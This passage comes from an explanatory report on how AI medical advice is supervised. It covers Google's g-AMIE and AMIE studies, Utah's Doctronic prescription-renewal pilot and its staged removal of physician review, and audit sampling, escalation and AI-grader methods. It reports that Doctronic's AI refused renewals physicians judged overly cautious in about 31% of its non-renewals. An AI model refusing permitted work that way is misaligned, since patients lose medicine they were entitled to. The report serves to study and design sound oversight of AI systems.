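Evaluators rated each case before and after the reviewer's edits, which gives some idea of whether prior review improved the advice, or at least removed mistakes. The edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. They improved the physicians' diagnoses in 12 cases and those of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 10. For g-AMIE's plans, edits tended to improve the follow-up arrangements but make the choice of tests worse.

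Part of this may be a statistical effect, because a diagnosis that starts with a high rating has more room to fall than to rise. The ratings also did not reflect some useful edits, such as the warning that the reviewer added for Amy. Still, the evaluators considered the reviewer's decision appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's cases and in less than half of the control groups' cases. In 26 of the 60 g-AMIE cases, they thought the reviewer had not edited the message properly.

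Experienced physicians may have gotten nearly half of these messages wrong, but disagreement among physicians about what a good message contains probably explains much of the result. Nobody told the reviewers whether they were working in an emergency department or a family practice, and some edited with billing in mind while others wrote for the patient. Stutz and Harris (2025), in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, also note that only one evaluator per case rated whether g-AMIE kept to the ban, although raters had disagreed considerably in earlier work.

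The procedure ensured that a licensed physician took responsibility for every message, but it did not make g-AMIE's diagnoses more accurate. Its main benefit might be stopping a rare, dangerous message, but 60 cases are far too few to measure that.

### Why the clinicians may have done worse

The control groups had not trained for this job, whereas Google had built g-AMIE for it. They had to interview someone by typing, keep their opinion to themselves and write it up for a stranger. Medical schools teach physicians to form a diagnosis while they ask questions, and in practice physicians tell patients what they think. Nurses learn a style of interviewing that focuses more on the patient's experience, which may be why the second group did better than the physicians. Its members also had more years of practice, though experience made no clear difference within the group.

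Counting the warning symptoms covered favors a system that can keep asking questions without fatigue. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that a good clinician would not be expected to cover all ten. g-AMIE can also write a long note very quickly, while busy nurses learn to keep theirs short. Stutz and Harris conclude that the trial's results probably understate clinicians' abilities considerably and do not show that g-AMIE is better than clinicians. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the research and employed everyone who wrote the paper.

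The comparison leaves out an arrangement that a clinic might prefer, in which a nurse talks to the patient and the AI writes the note. It also provides little evidence about real patients, who may be frightened, vague or slow to type.

### Real patients in Boston

Google next studied AMIE in a clinic, with a different form of supervision. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 adults who had booked urgent appointments at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Up to five days before the visit, each patient had a text chat with a newer version of AMIE. This version told patients about possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor, and no physician approved the advice first.

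Instead, a physician watched every chat live through a shared screen, with camera and microphone off. The physician had to stop the chat in any of four situations:

- someone was at immediate risk of harming themselves or others
- the conversation with the AI caused the patient significant distress
- the physician saw a potential for clinical harm
- the patient asked to stop

Afterwards, the physician spoke to the patient to answer questions and correct any mistakes.

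The supervisors stopped none of the 100 chats but made a remark to the patient in three. One supervisor asked further questions to rule out an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and the third corrected AMIE, which had mistaken a past operation for a future one. Two of these remarks concerned urgency, which g-AMIE's design leaves until the physician's review.

It is encouraging that no chat was stopped, but an uncommon danger could easily fail to appear in 100 chats. The patients were also at fairly low risk. The clinic had already sent emergencies elsewhere, and the study excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone who had only a phone. Two people who began a chat turned out to have a pregnancy or mental health concern that their booking did not mention, so screening by the stated reason for a visit is unreliable. Patients knew a doctor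 was watching, which may have changed what they typed.

AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases, and its first choice was right in 55. Evaluators found its treatment plans, which neither patients nor their doctors saw, about as safe as the doctors' plans but less practical and less cost-effective. The doctors had the advantage of being able to examine the patient and read the medical record in addition to AMIE's transcript. However, in 16 of the 60 surveys that doctors returned, they said they had not had a chance to look at the transcript or summary before the visit.

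Live supervision protects the patient fastest, but it takes up one physician for the entire conversation and another for the appointment. Some companies have looked for something in between. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan, whose replies a general practitioner must rate within 15 minutes. The practitioner can edit a reply or take over the conversation. K Health's chatbot is closer to g-AMIE. It interviews the patient and suggests diagnoses and treatments, but a clinician reads the transcript and deals with the patient.

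Google has also begun a larger trial with the healthcare provider Included Health, comparing AI with standard care for patients across the United States. Schaekermann and Chen announced it in February 2026 in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, and Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes it as ongoing. The announcement does not explain how people will supervise the AI, though supervision matters as much for the result as the AI's skill.

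### How many cases a physician can approve

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 60% as long as a full text consultation took physicians in an earlier Google study. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different physicians. Reviewing a g-AMIE case took slightly longer than reviewing one from either control group because g-AMIE's notes were longer.

The number of cases a physician can approve in a day depends on how long the full consultation would have taken. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), physicians spent an average of 9.3 minutes on each simulated video call, and typing usually takes longer than talking. The estimates below therefore assume that text consultations take 10, 15 or 20 minutes and that physicians work 20 eight-hour days a month with no breaks or other duties. The last two columns are for a service that handles a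 million consultations a month, about two-thirds of NHS 111's monthly call volume.

| Full text consultation | Review time per case | Reviews per physician per day | Physicians needed to review every case | Physicians needed without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 6 minutes | 80 | 625 | 1,042 |
| 15 minutes | 9 minutes | 53 | 938 | 1,563 |
| 20 minutes | 12 minutes | 40 | 1,250 | 2,083 |

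In the trial, reviewers declined to send g-AMIE's message in 4 of 60 cases. At that rate, about 67,000 patients a month would need a follow-up consultation. If each consultation took 15 minutes, the service would need another 104 physicians, and the saving would shrink from 40% to about 33%.

The physician does not have to be present during the chat, so a service can spread reviews over the day and across time zones. But a backlog can build up quickly. A million consultations a month is about 33,000 a day. If the service has just enough physicians to review them and a tenth are absent, about 3,300 patients will still be waiting at the end of the day, and some may have urgent symptoms such as vomiting blood.

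Reviewers might become faster with practice or if g-AMIE wrote shorter notes, but better drafts alone may not save much time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), a study of 24 cases, three physicians found AI-written drafts about as good as their own but saved no time overall, because they still had to verify everything. Reviewers in the g-AMIE trial found editing mentally demanding, and a reviewer who approves 50 cases a day may stop reading closely.

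Prior review could therefore let the same physicians serve perhaps 50% more patients. That would be valuable in a country with enough physicians to do the reviews, but it would do little for places that rely on CHWs because they have hardly any physicians. To grow much further, a service has to let some advice reach patients without a physician's approval, as Utah plans to do in stages for AI prescription renewals.

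## Utah's staged reduction of physician review for AI prescription renewals

Utah has agreed to let Doctronic, a company that runs a health chatbot and a telehealth practice, use its AI for one narrow task, renewing prescriptions for state residents. At first, a physician must approve each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, just as a physician must approve every case handled by Google's g-AMIE. If the results are good, physicians will check renewals only afterwards, and eventually only a sample of them.

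The contract dates from October 2025, renewals began in December according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026), and the state announced the program in January 2026. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is signed despite being titled a draft. The Office can temporarily relax state rules so companies can test AI products. The Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses Utah's physicians, is also a party to the agreement.

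### What the AI may renew

The AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid painkiller. The original list had 192 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. The state has since removed two, the heart rhythm drug flecainide and a headache pill containing the sedative butalbital.

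Suppose a woman has run out of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

1. She proves her identity online and photographs her pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system looks up her prescription in Surescripts, a national prescription database. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a physician.
3. The AI asks why she takes the drug, whether it is working, what side effects she has noticed, what else she takes, and whether her health has changed.
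4. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the AI recommends one. In the first phase a physician must approve it, and in later phases the system sends it straight to her pharmacy.

The AI must also hand over a case if the patient's answers conflict, if she may be having complications from the drug, or if the case is too complex. She can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist sees that an AI issued the renewal and can escalate it to a Doctronic physician, so the pharmacist may be able to stop a mistake before she takes the drug.

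These triggers are less exact than a CHW's danger signs. The agreement refers to "predetermined safety thresholds" for complexity but doesn't list them, so an outsider reading a transcript couldn't always tell whether the AI should have escalated. A later Utah agreement with Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, is more specific. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's AI must hand over any patient who shows signs of suicidal thoughts or mania, has severe side effects, or is pregnant.

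### The three phases and the meaning of 250

*As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs* (Nolan, 2026) described the program as the first in the United States to let an AI prescribe without a doctor's oversight. This description fits the program's goal better than its first phase, in which a physician approves everything. The table compares Doctronic's phases with those of two later pilots. Nolla Health's AI may diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams for it.

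| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before the pharmacy gets the prescription | First 250 prescriptions in each medication group | First 250 requests | Every prescription, by two independent physicians |
| Agreement required to move on | No published pass mark | Above 98% | At least 95%, with no missed safety stops |
| Review afterwards | Every decision for the next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, with agreement above 99% | Weekly |
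| Long-term sample | 5% to 10% a month | Random monthly sample | At least 10% a month |

Accounts differ on whether Doctronic's threshold of 250 refers to patients or prescriptions. The signed agreement refers to the first 250 patients, as does *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The state later changed the rule. As the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains, each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the Office's approval.

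Having each drug group advance separately makes the rule much safer. With 192 drugs, 250 patients in total would have averaged little more than one patient per drug, and a run of good decisions about blood pressure pills could have ended prior review for blood thinners. If the groups are the nine classes in the original drug list, physicians must approve 2,250 prescriptions before every class can leave phase 1. Even 250 clean reviews in a group provide little evidence about rare errors.

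The agreement lists the measures the state will use to judge Doctronic, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but not the results required. The Office says it approves and publishes the benchmarks in its pilots, yet this document doesn't state what rate of physician agreement with the AI would keep Doctronic in phase 1. The later pilots fixed this by setting numbers in advance.

### What the company's physicians found

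The first five months of results came from Doctronic's own physicians. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the reviewer asked for more information and a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. When the AI did not recommend renewal, physicians agreed 69% of the time and called it overly cautious in the other 31%.

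For 1,000 cases, these rates would give roughly the following results, if the last two percentages apply to every case in which the AI did not recommend renewal:

| AI's decision | Physicians' view | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| Renew | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Do not renew | Physician agreed | 193 |
| Do not renew | Physician thought the AI too cautious | 87 |

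The AI was therefore about four times as likely to refuse a renewal that a physician would have allowed as to recommend one that two physicians opposed. Refusing too many renewals is the better error for a new system, but a patient whose renewal is delayed may miss doses.

The 91% figure is more informative than the 97%. Second physicians looked only at cases in which the first had doubts, so their opinions could raise the AI's score but never lower it. If they had also reviewed a sample of the 655 approvals, they might have objected to some. *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that State of Utah officials prepared for the Medical Licensing Board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another. If so, 91% may be about as high as the AI can score, because physicians honestly disagree. Legion's requirement of more than 98% could then pressure reviewers to approve cases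 they would otherwise question.

Doctronic's reviewers also have an interest in the outcome, because their employer needs good results to leave phase 1. Even honest reviewers may give the AI the benefit of the doubt. The reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so if the AI failed to ask about a fainting spell, the reviewer probably would not have known about it.

The program remains small. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained Doctronic's reports to the state, and the radio station KUER published the data in October 2026. According to the summary in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), patients made 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. That is less than 26%, far below the 72% in the earlier results. The earlier figure probably leaves out requests that ended before the AI reached a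 decision, such as those for drugs not on the list. If only completed renewals count toward the threshold of 250, at most two medication groups could have reached it by the end of September.

Both physicians disagreed with the AI over a safety concern in 13 of the reviewed renewals, or roughly 2% if they reviewed about 600. At that rate, a service that renewed 10,000 prescriptions a month without prior review would issue about 200 a month that two physicians would have stopped. A 10% sample would contain about 20 of them.

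No one has linked a serious injury to the program. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate" at most. But physicians were approving every renewal, so the record mostly reflects the AI and the physicians together. The Office also had no robust evidence of benefit yet because it had left most of those measures for later phases.

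The state has started its own review of Doctronic's figures. According to Nonalgorithmic, the review was only just starting in October, with ten volunteer clinicians instead of an official auditor. Seven months after the January launch, Fierce Healthcare still described the pilot as in phase 1. The first term ended in October 2026, and the Office said any extension would need a new decision.

### The Medical Board's case for suspension

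On April 20, 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the program immediately. They argued that a refill is a clinical decision, in which the prescriber checks whether the dose is still right, whether the drug still works, and whether new side effects or other medicines have made it dangerous. A patient who keeps renewing without that assessment could spend months or years on an outdated treatment. The Board had learned of the agreement only after the AI was in use. The eleven members wanted medical professionals to review such proposals before they could put patients at risk, and accused the state of letting financial motives override that duty.

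Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs the Board, told the Associated Press that when he sees patients after six months, their histories have often changed. None of the five AI specialists who oversee the program is a doctor, according to the same AP story (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, ABC News, 2026). In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the Board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

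State officials refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they said that a licensed physician was still approving every renewal, so patients were already getting the normal standard of care. Several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and the state had adopted many of their suggestions. Doctronic would have to demonstrate safety before each reduction in review, and the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. The officials denied any financial interest in the result. They described the Board's role as advisory but invited it to examine the data and future proposals. The two sides have since set up a working group.

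The reply is a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension. If a physician checks each renewal properly, stopping the pilot would protect few patients and end the collection of evidence. The reply is a weaker answer to the Board's main objection, which concerns what happens once physicians stop checking. However, the Board describes how physicians should handle refills, and busy practices often fall short of that.

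In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*, Doctronic's founders argue that the existing system is the greater risk because 125,000 Americans die each year from not taking their medicines as prescribed. But one of them, Matt Pavelle, attributes only about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting prescriptions, including their cost. That would be about 37,500 deaths, and faster renewals could prevent only some of them.

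### What the AI cannot see

Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but not blood tests, blood pressure readings or doctors' notes. A prescription may still look active even though a hospital stopped the drug last month. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated May 6, considers whether the AI should have to obtain the patient's medical record before renewing a prescription.

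The case for a requirement is strongest for chronic diseases, which most of these drugs treat. A dose may no longer be right if the patient's kidney function or blood pressure has changed since the last visit. As researchers wrote in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, in a line that Nonalgorithmic quotes, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

The Office replies that many human prescribers don't see the record either. Doctors covering for a colleague approve refills with little individual review, telehealth services often have no earlier records, and Utah pharmacists may already supply an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. A strict requirement would also exclude some of the people who most need another way to get their medicine. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. The Office concedes that an emergency doctor can examine the patient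 and a pharmacist may know her, while the AI has only the conversation and the database.

The memo recommended a compromise. On the first or second visit, Doctronic would encourage the patient to share her record or accept a free telehealth appointment. If she declined, it would record her reason and could still renew the drug.

One of the Office's arguments for this softer rule is weak. The memo describes the list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but it also calls for current test results before the AI renews certain blood thinners, and for a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. The record therefore matters for some drugs on the list.

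For the blood thinners, the Office also proposed fixed questions about unusual bruising, blood in the urine and planned surgery. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. This resembles the CHW's list of danger signs, and an auditor could easily check it, but it still depends on the patient noticing and reporting the symptom.

### Who answers for a harmful renewal

The physician's name on a Doctronic renewal offers less accountability than a patient might expect. When a doctor wrongly renews a drug, the patient can complain to the licensing authority or sue for malpractice. A licensed physician's name appears on every Doctronic renewal, including those in the later phases that no physician will have read. The Office states in its FAQ that the licensing standards for these clinicians are "untouched". Under the signed agreement, however, the Division of Professional Licensing will not enforce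 several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a physician merely for being the named prescriber, if the physician has no direct contact with the patient.

The agreement leaves the patient's right to sue intact, and the Office requires insurance or self-insurance that covers harm by the AI. But in its terms of service, Doctronic asserted that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied that its services created a doctor-patient relationship, and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the limit would nearly always be $200. In May the Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for claims about renewals. It now says that participating companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

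The agreement also exempts the AI from the usual telehealth duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. Doctronic must log the AI's decisions for review, but a patient who wanted to prove that the AI had ignored a symptom might struggle to get the evidence. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, notes that courts have not settled who is liable for such errors, mostly because nobody has brought such cases. Federal law adds uncertainty. Doctronic considers its AI part of medical practice, which states regulate, and its executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought permission from the Food and Drug Administration.

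### Earning independence on a narrow task

New health workers gain independence in a similar way. At South East Coast's ambulance trust, for example, 111 call handlers move to the lighter audit tier. Even Utah's final phase is stricter than that tier, since its sample of 5% to 10% is several times the share of a full-time handler's calls that auditors check. Utah's officials also draw the parallel with health workers in their slides for the Board, which suggest that an AI might one day earn a license through a "digital residency", named after the supervised years that follow medical school.

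The trust's auditors also work for the organization they audit, but the trust doesn't need any particular handler to pass, whereas Doctronic's business depends on its AI passing. The trust can return a handler to closer audit after one failure. Doctronic's agreement lets the state end the pilot but contains no automatic step back to prior review. Under Nolla's pilot, by contrast, the AI must stop acting alone after a severe adverse event, and full physician review must resume.

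Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz has said the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where the system has been too cautious. If the company does this after phase 1, physicians will have tested a more cautious system than the one patients then use. The sensible remedy would be for physicians to again review renewals of the affected drugs before they are issued.

Renewal is also a much easier task than triage. A doctor has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug, so the AI only has to decide whether to continue it or refer the case to a physician. Renewal errors usually cause harm more slowly, so retrospective review is more useful than it is in triage, where a missed heart attack or pneumonia can do serious harm before anyone reviews the advice. A physician who finds a bad 90-day renewal after a week can still phone the patient before she takes the remaining 83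 days of tablets.

Utah is already moving to harder tasks. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reported in October on pilots for acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. State officials had about 40 further proposals for the Board to help evaluate. So far they have kept emergency and acute care out of every pilot. Mello considers most of Doctronic's drugs low risk but warns that approving one use of AI can quickly lead to much wider use than intended.

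## Supervision rules that carry over to AI triage and advice

The share of cases that a second person sees ranges from 100% in Google's trial to less than 1% for an experienced 111 call handler.

| Case | Who checks | When, and what share | What triggers escalation | What follows an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMCI nurses in Benin | Visiting supervisors | Afterwards; 29% of planned visits took place | Danger sign or severe illness | Feedback at a visit |
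| CHWs in Mali | Full-time supervisors | One observed session a month, plus the CHW's forms | Danger sign | Private feedback, with a dashboard for some |
| Severe malaria referrals | Nobody, outside the study | The CHW may never hear whether the child arrived | Danger sign in a child with fever | No routine response |
| NHS 111 call handlers | Trained auditors | During or after the call; about 0.75% to 3% of calls | Answers to the software's questions | Feedback by a deadline, support plan, closer audit |
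| ASHABot | Nurse-midwives | After the bot fails to answer; 16% of clinical questions | No answer in the bot's documents | No set response to a wrong answer |
| AI Consult | AI checks the clinical officer | During every visit | Red alert | Officer must acknowledge the alert, may reject the advice |
| g-AMIE | Physician | Before the patient sees the advice; every case | None before the review | Physician edits the message or asks for a consultation |
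| Doctronic | Company physicians | Before, for 250 prescriptions per drug group; after, for the next 1,000 patients; then 5% to 10% | Conflicting answers, possible complications, complexity, patient's request | Second physician looks; the state may end the pilot |

In most of these systems, certain findings require a handover. Only 111 and Utah's pilot base the amount of checking on past performance. Apart from the CHW's three-day follow-up, whoever gave the advice rarely learns what happened to the patient.

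A service could combine the best of these rules. Suppose it uses one AI model for a million triage chats a month, and a reviewer takes five minutes to read each one. A full-time employee works 160 hours a month.

### How many cases to read

A small audit can easily miss unsafe call handling. If a proportion *p* of a handler's calls are unsafe, the chance that an audit of *n* calls includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The ambulance trust SECAmb audits three calls a month for each experienced 111 handler. If 5% of a handler's calls are unsafe, the chance of auditing at least one of them is 14% in a month and 60% over six months, after 18 audits. A handler who takes 200 calls a month will have handled about 60 calls unsafely by then.

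Even if reviewers find no errors in *n* cases, the true error rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It follows from the same formula, because (1 − *p*)^*n* falls to 5% when *n* × *p* is about 3. If Doctronic's physicians approved 250 renewals in a drug group without finding an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%.

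Judging one AI model takes far fewer audits than judging a large staff. A million calls a month would occupy 5,000 handlers at 200 calls each, and auditors learn little about one handler from another's calls. At three audits per handler, they would listen to 15,000 calls and still miss most of the unsafe handlers each month. A random sample of 3,000 chats from a single model has a 95% chance of including at least one error if the error rate is 0.1%. The sample size needed is the same whether the model holds a million chats or a hundred million. Reading 3,000 chats takes 250 hours.

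Random samples often miss errors that affect a small group of patients. Suppose the AI gives wrong advice to 10% of infants with cold hands and feet, who make up one chat in 1,000. A hundred infants a month would get wrong advice, but that is only one chat in 10,000. Auditors would need to read about 30,000 random chats, which would take 2,500 hours, for a 95% chance of seeing one of these errors. If they sampled only chats about these infants, they would need to read about 30, which would take two and a half hours. SECAmb does something similar in the months when its auditors pick calls about chest pain or cardiac arrest. The AI service could define 50 groups by age, symptom, pregnancy and language, and read 30 chats from each in 125 hours a month. It would still need the random sample to find problems in groups nobody had thought to define.

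These figures assume that auditors recognize every error. If they recognize only three in four, they need 4,000 random chats instead of 3,000.

### Lot quality assurance sampling

Any triage service makes some errors, so managers also need a rule for deciding when there are too many. Many health programs use lot quality assurance sampling (LQAS). *Tracking the Quality of Care for Sick Children* (Oladele, Ormond and colleagues, 2012) traces it to factory inspection in the 1920s. An inspector draws a small random sample from a batch of goods, called a lot, and rejects the lot if the sample contains more defects than a preset limit. In a health program, the lot may be a district, a clinic or one worker's patients.

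The planner chooses a level of quality that should pass, a lower level that should fail, and an acceptable risk of each mistake. These choices determine the sample size and the pass mark. Miller, English and colleagues (2018), in *Quality of care in integrated community case management services in Bugoye, Uganda*, applied the method to 23 volunteer CHWs. They wanted to pass workers who managed 90% of children correctly and fail those who managed 70%, with at most a 10% risk of either mistake. This required 25 random records per worker, and a worker passed if at least 21 were correct.

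Nine of the 23 workers passed. They treated malaria, pneumonia and diarrhoea well, but often failed to refer children with a fever and a negative malaria test. A computer program compared each record with the protocol. The researchers graded 125 records by hand and agreed with the program every time, so software can do this kind of audit when the rules are explicit and the record is complete.

A pass or fail result is least reliable for workers whose accuracy is between the two thresholds. A worker who is right 90% of the time has a 90% chance of passing this test, and one who is right 70% of the time has a 9% chance. A worker at 80%, the median score in Uganda, has a 42% chance.

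Smaller samples identify only very poor work. In the Nigerian state of Jigawa, Oladele and colleagues had observers watch a worker treat six children and allowed one error per task. A worker who performs a task correctly half the time has only an 11% chance of passing this test, while one who performs it correctly 80% of the time has a 66% chance. None of the 21 facilities in the survey passed even this lenient test on the full set of assessment tasks.

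The thresholds should be much stricter for AI triage. Suppose a service accepts serious undertriage in 1% of chats and considers 3% unacceptable. Physicians could read 500 random chats and pass the model if they find no more than eight such errors. A model with a 1% error rate would pass 93% of the time, one with a 2% rate about a third of the time, and one with a 3% rate 4% of the time. Reading the chats would take 42 hours in total, or about five minutes each.

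*Review of Lot Quality Assurance Sampling* describes the method as a one-sided test that starts by assuming performance is below the minimum. This makes sense for a new AI model, because the developer must then show that the model is good enough. The cases must also be independent. Hedt-Gauthier, Mitsunaga and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling*, designed data checks for Rwanda's CHW program and found that sampling in clusters raises the risk of a wrong decision, so 500 chats from one weekend in flu season are weaker evidence than 500 spread over a month.

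### How many patients to hand over

Escalation creates far more work than auditing, mostly for patients who turn out not to have emergencies. Suppose 1% of the million chats involve an emergency, and the AI flags 95% of those (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity). It would flag 9,500 patients with emergencies and 99,000 without, so fewer than one in 11 flagged patients would have an emergency. Sending them all straight to hospital would overwhelm emergency departments. A nurse could phone each one first, but at ten minutes a call this would take 113 full-time nurses.

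The service can adjust the threshold at which the AI flags a patient. The first and third rows below are invented, but any system faces a similar trade-off:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Patients flagged | Emergencies missed | Nurse hours | Full-time nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 97% | 38,200 | 1,500 | 6,367 | 40 |
| 95% | 90% | 108,500 | 500 | 18,083 | 113 |
| 99% | 80% | 207,900 | 100 | 34,650 | 217 |

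Moving from the first row to the second finds 1,000 more emergencies, at about 12 nurse hours each, and moving to the third finds another 400, at about 41 hours each. The last step may still be worthwhile if many of those 400 patients would otherwise die or suffer permanent harm, but the same nurses might save more lives elsewhere.

The threshold also has to suit the number of nurses available. With 80 nurses and the middle threshold, 31,700 flagged patients a month would get no call, much like the ASHAs whose questions the nurse-midwives never answered. The most dangerous cases shouldn't wait for a nurse's call. If a patient reports a danger sign from a fixed list, such as an infant who cannot drink, the AI should immediately tell the family to seek emergency care, and the nurse can call afterward. A CHW likewise refers such a child without asking permission.

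### Gaining and losing independence

A new model could start under prior review, with a physician approving each of its first 500 chats. If it passed the LQAS test, it would move to same-day review of the next 1,000, and then to sampled audit. Brodeur and colleagues describe a chatbot, Therabot, that stayed at roughly the same-day review stage. People monitored all its responses and contacted patients when a response was inappropriate. Five hundred random chats would contain only about five emergencies, so physicians should also test the model on a separate set of emergencies before it advances.

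The AI service also needs a demotion rule, like the one for 111 handlers. The rule could return the model to closer review if physicians found more than 45 serious errors in the 3,000 random chats they read each month. A model with a 1% serious-error rate would almost never exceed that limit, while one with a 2% rate would exceed it about 97% of the time. A single death or serious injury after a missed danger sign should also return the affected group of patients to prior review, without waiting for the month's total.

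The service can set a different tier for each group of patients. If infants account for 2% of chats, prior review of those chats alone, at six minutes each, would take 2,000 hours a month, or the work of about 13 physicians. Adults with a cold could stay on sampled audit.

A new version of the model should go through supervision from the beginning, because the old version's record may not apply to it. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, notes that a provider's updates can change a model's answers, so test results apply only to the versions tested. The service would therefore need a contract that lets it decide when to switch versions. To limit the work, the new version could handle 1,500 chats under the first two levels of review while the old version handled the rest. This would take 133 hours. The old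 version should stay available afterwards so that the service can return to it if the new one fails.

The same applies to smaller changes that could affect the advice, such as new instructions, reference documents or escalation thresholds.

### Following the patient

The referral losses in the severe malaria study are a reason to check whether patients arrive. Suppose nurses send 20,000 of the flagged patients to a hospital or clinic. Patients could get an automatic message later that day asking whether someone has seen them. If 70% say yes, staff would phone the other 6,000 to ask what is stopping them and help with transport or a nearer clinic. At five minutes a call, this would take 500 hours, or about a month of full-time work for three people.

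Some of the confirmations will be wrong. In Zambia, Mwanza, Zulu and colleagues used lot quality assurance sampling to check whether community health workers had contacted the households they reported (*Use of Lot quality assurance sampling surveys*, 2017). The AI service could similarly compare a sample of reported arrivals with hospital registers. Totals alone can hide such mistakes. Miller and colleagues found a reaction to medicine in their sample of 575 visits, although the program's monthly reports had recorded none in all 5,462 visits.

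Hospital records can also reveal undertriage. If the service can link its chats to those records, auditors should read every chat in which the AI advised waiting and the patient was in hospital within a day. With 3,000 such patients a month, this would take 250 hours. These chats are much more likely than random ones to contain a dangerous mistake, although some patients get worse after sound advice. In England, confidentiality rules have hindered such reviews, so the service should arrange access to the data before it launches.

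### AI graders as first-line auditors

Physicians who read 3,000 random chats see 0.3% of the total. An AI grader, an LLM that scores another system's answers against written criteria, could grade every chat. This would cost $40,000 a month at the $0.04 per patient that Penda paid in model fees.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies of AI graders. In the 13 studies whose simple agreement rates it compared, the graders agreed with human experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. Simple agreement can be misleading when errors are rare. If 95% of answers are safe, a grader that approves everything will agree with a perfect physician 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by scoring chance-level agreement as 0 and perfect agreement as 1. Its median across ten studies was 0.78, which is fairly strong. But agreement depends heavily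 on the choice of expert. One grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority only 51% of the time.

Physicians disagree with one another too, which limits how well any grader can do. A grader can agree with human reviewers as well as they agree with one another and still be wrong fairly often. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 judgments of AI answers to health questions from an OpenAI dataset. Physicians disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion in 22.5% of cases, and in 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. On a set of English cases in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the dataset, AI graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 for agreement with physicians, compared with 0.728 between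 physicians. For mental health chats, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.49 between the grader's safety ratings and a person's, and 0.41 between two people's.

Newer models do not solve the problem. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) tested graders against 9,217 physician scores. On three of five tasks, the best of three leading models agreed with physicians as well as physicians agreed with one another. On questions about managing a patient's care, the best model agreed with physicians 84% of the time, compared with 95% between physicians. The three models' average scores for the same answers differed by up to 17 percentage points, and the harshest grader on one task could be the most lenient on another. Training a smaller model on 2 to 46 physician-scored cases per task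 raised its agreement with physicians by 4 to 15 points. A triage service should therefore have its own physicians score some chats and use those scores to train and test the grader. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends testing a grader separately on each criterion, because a grader that judges facts well may judge safety badly.

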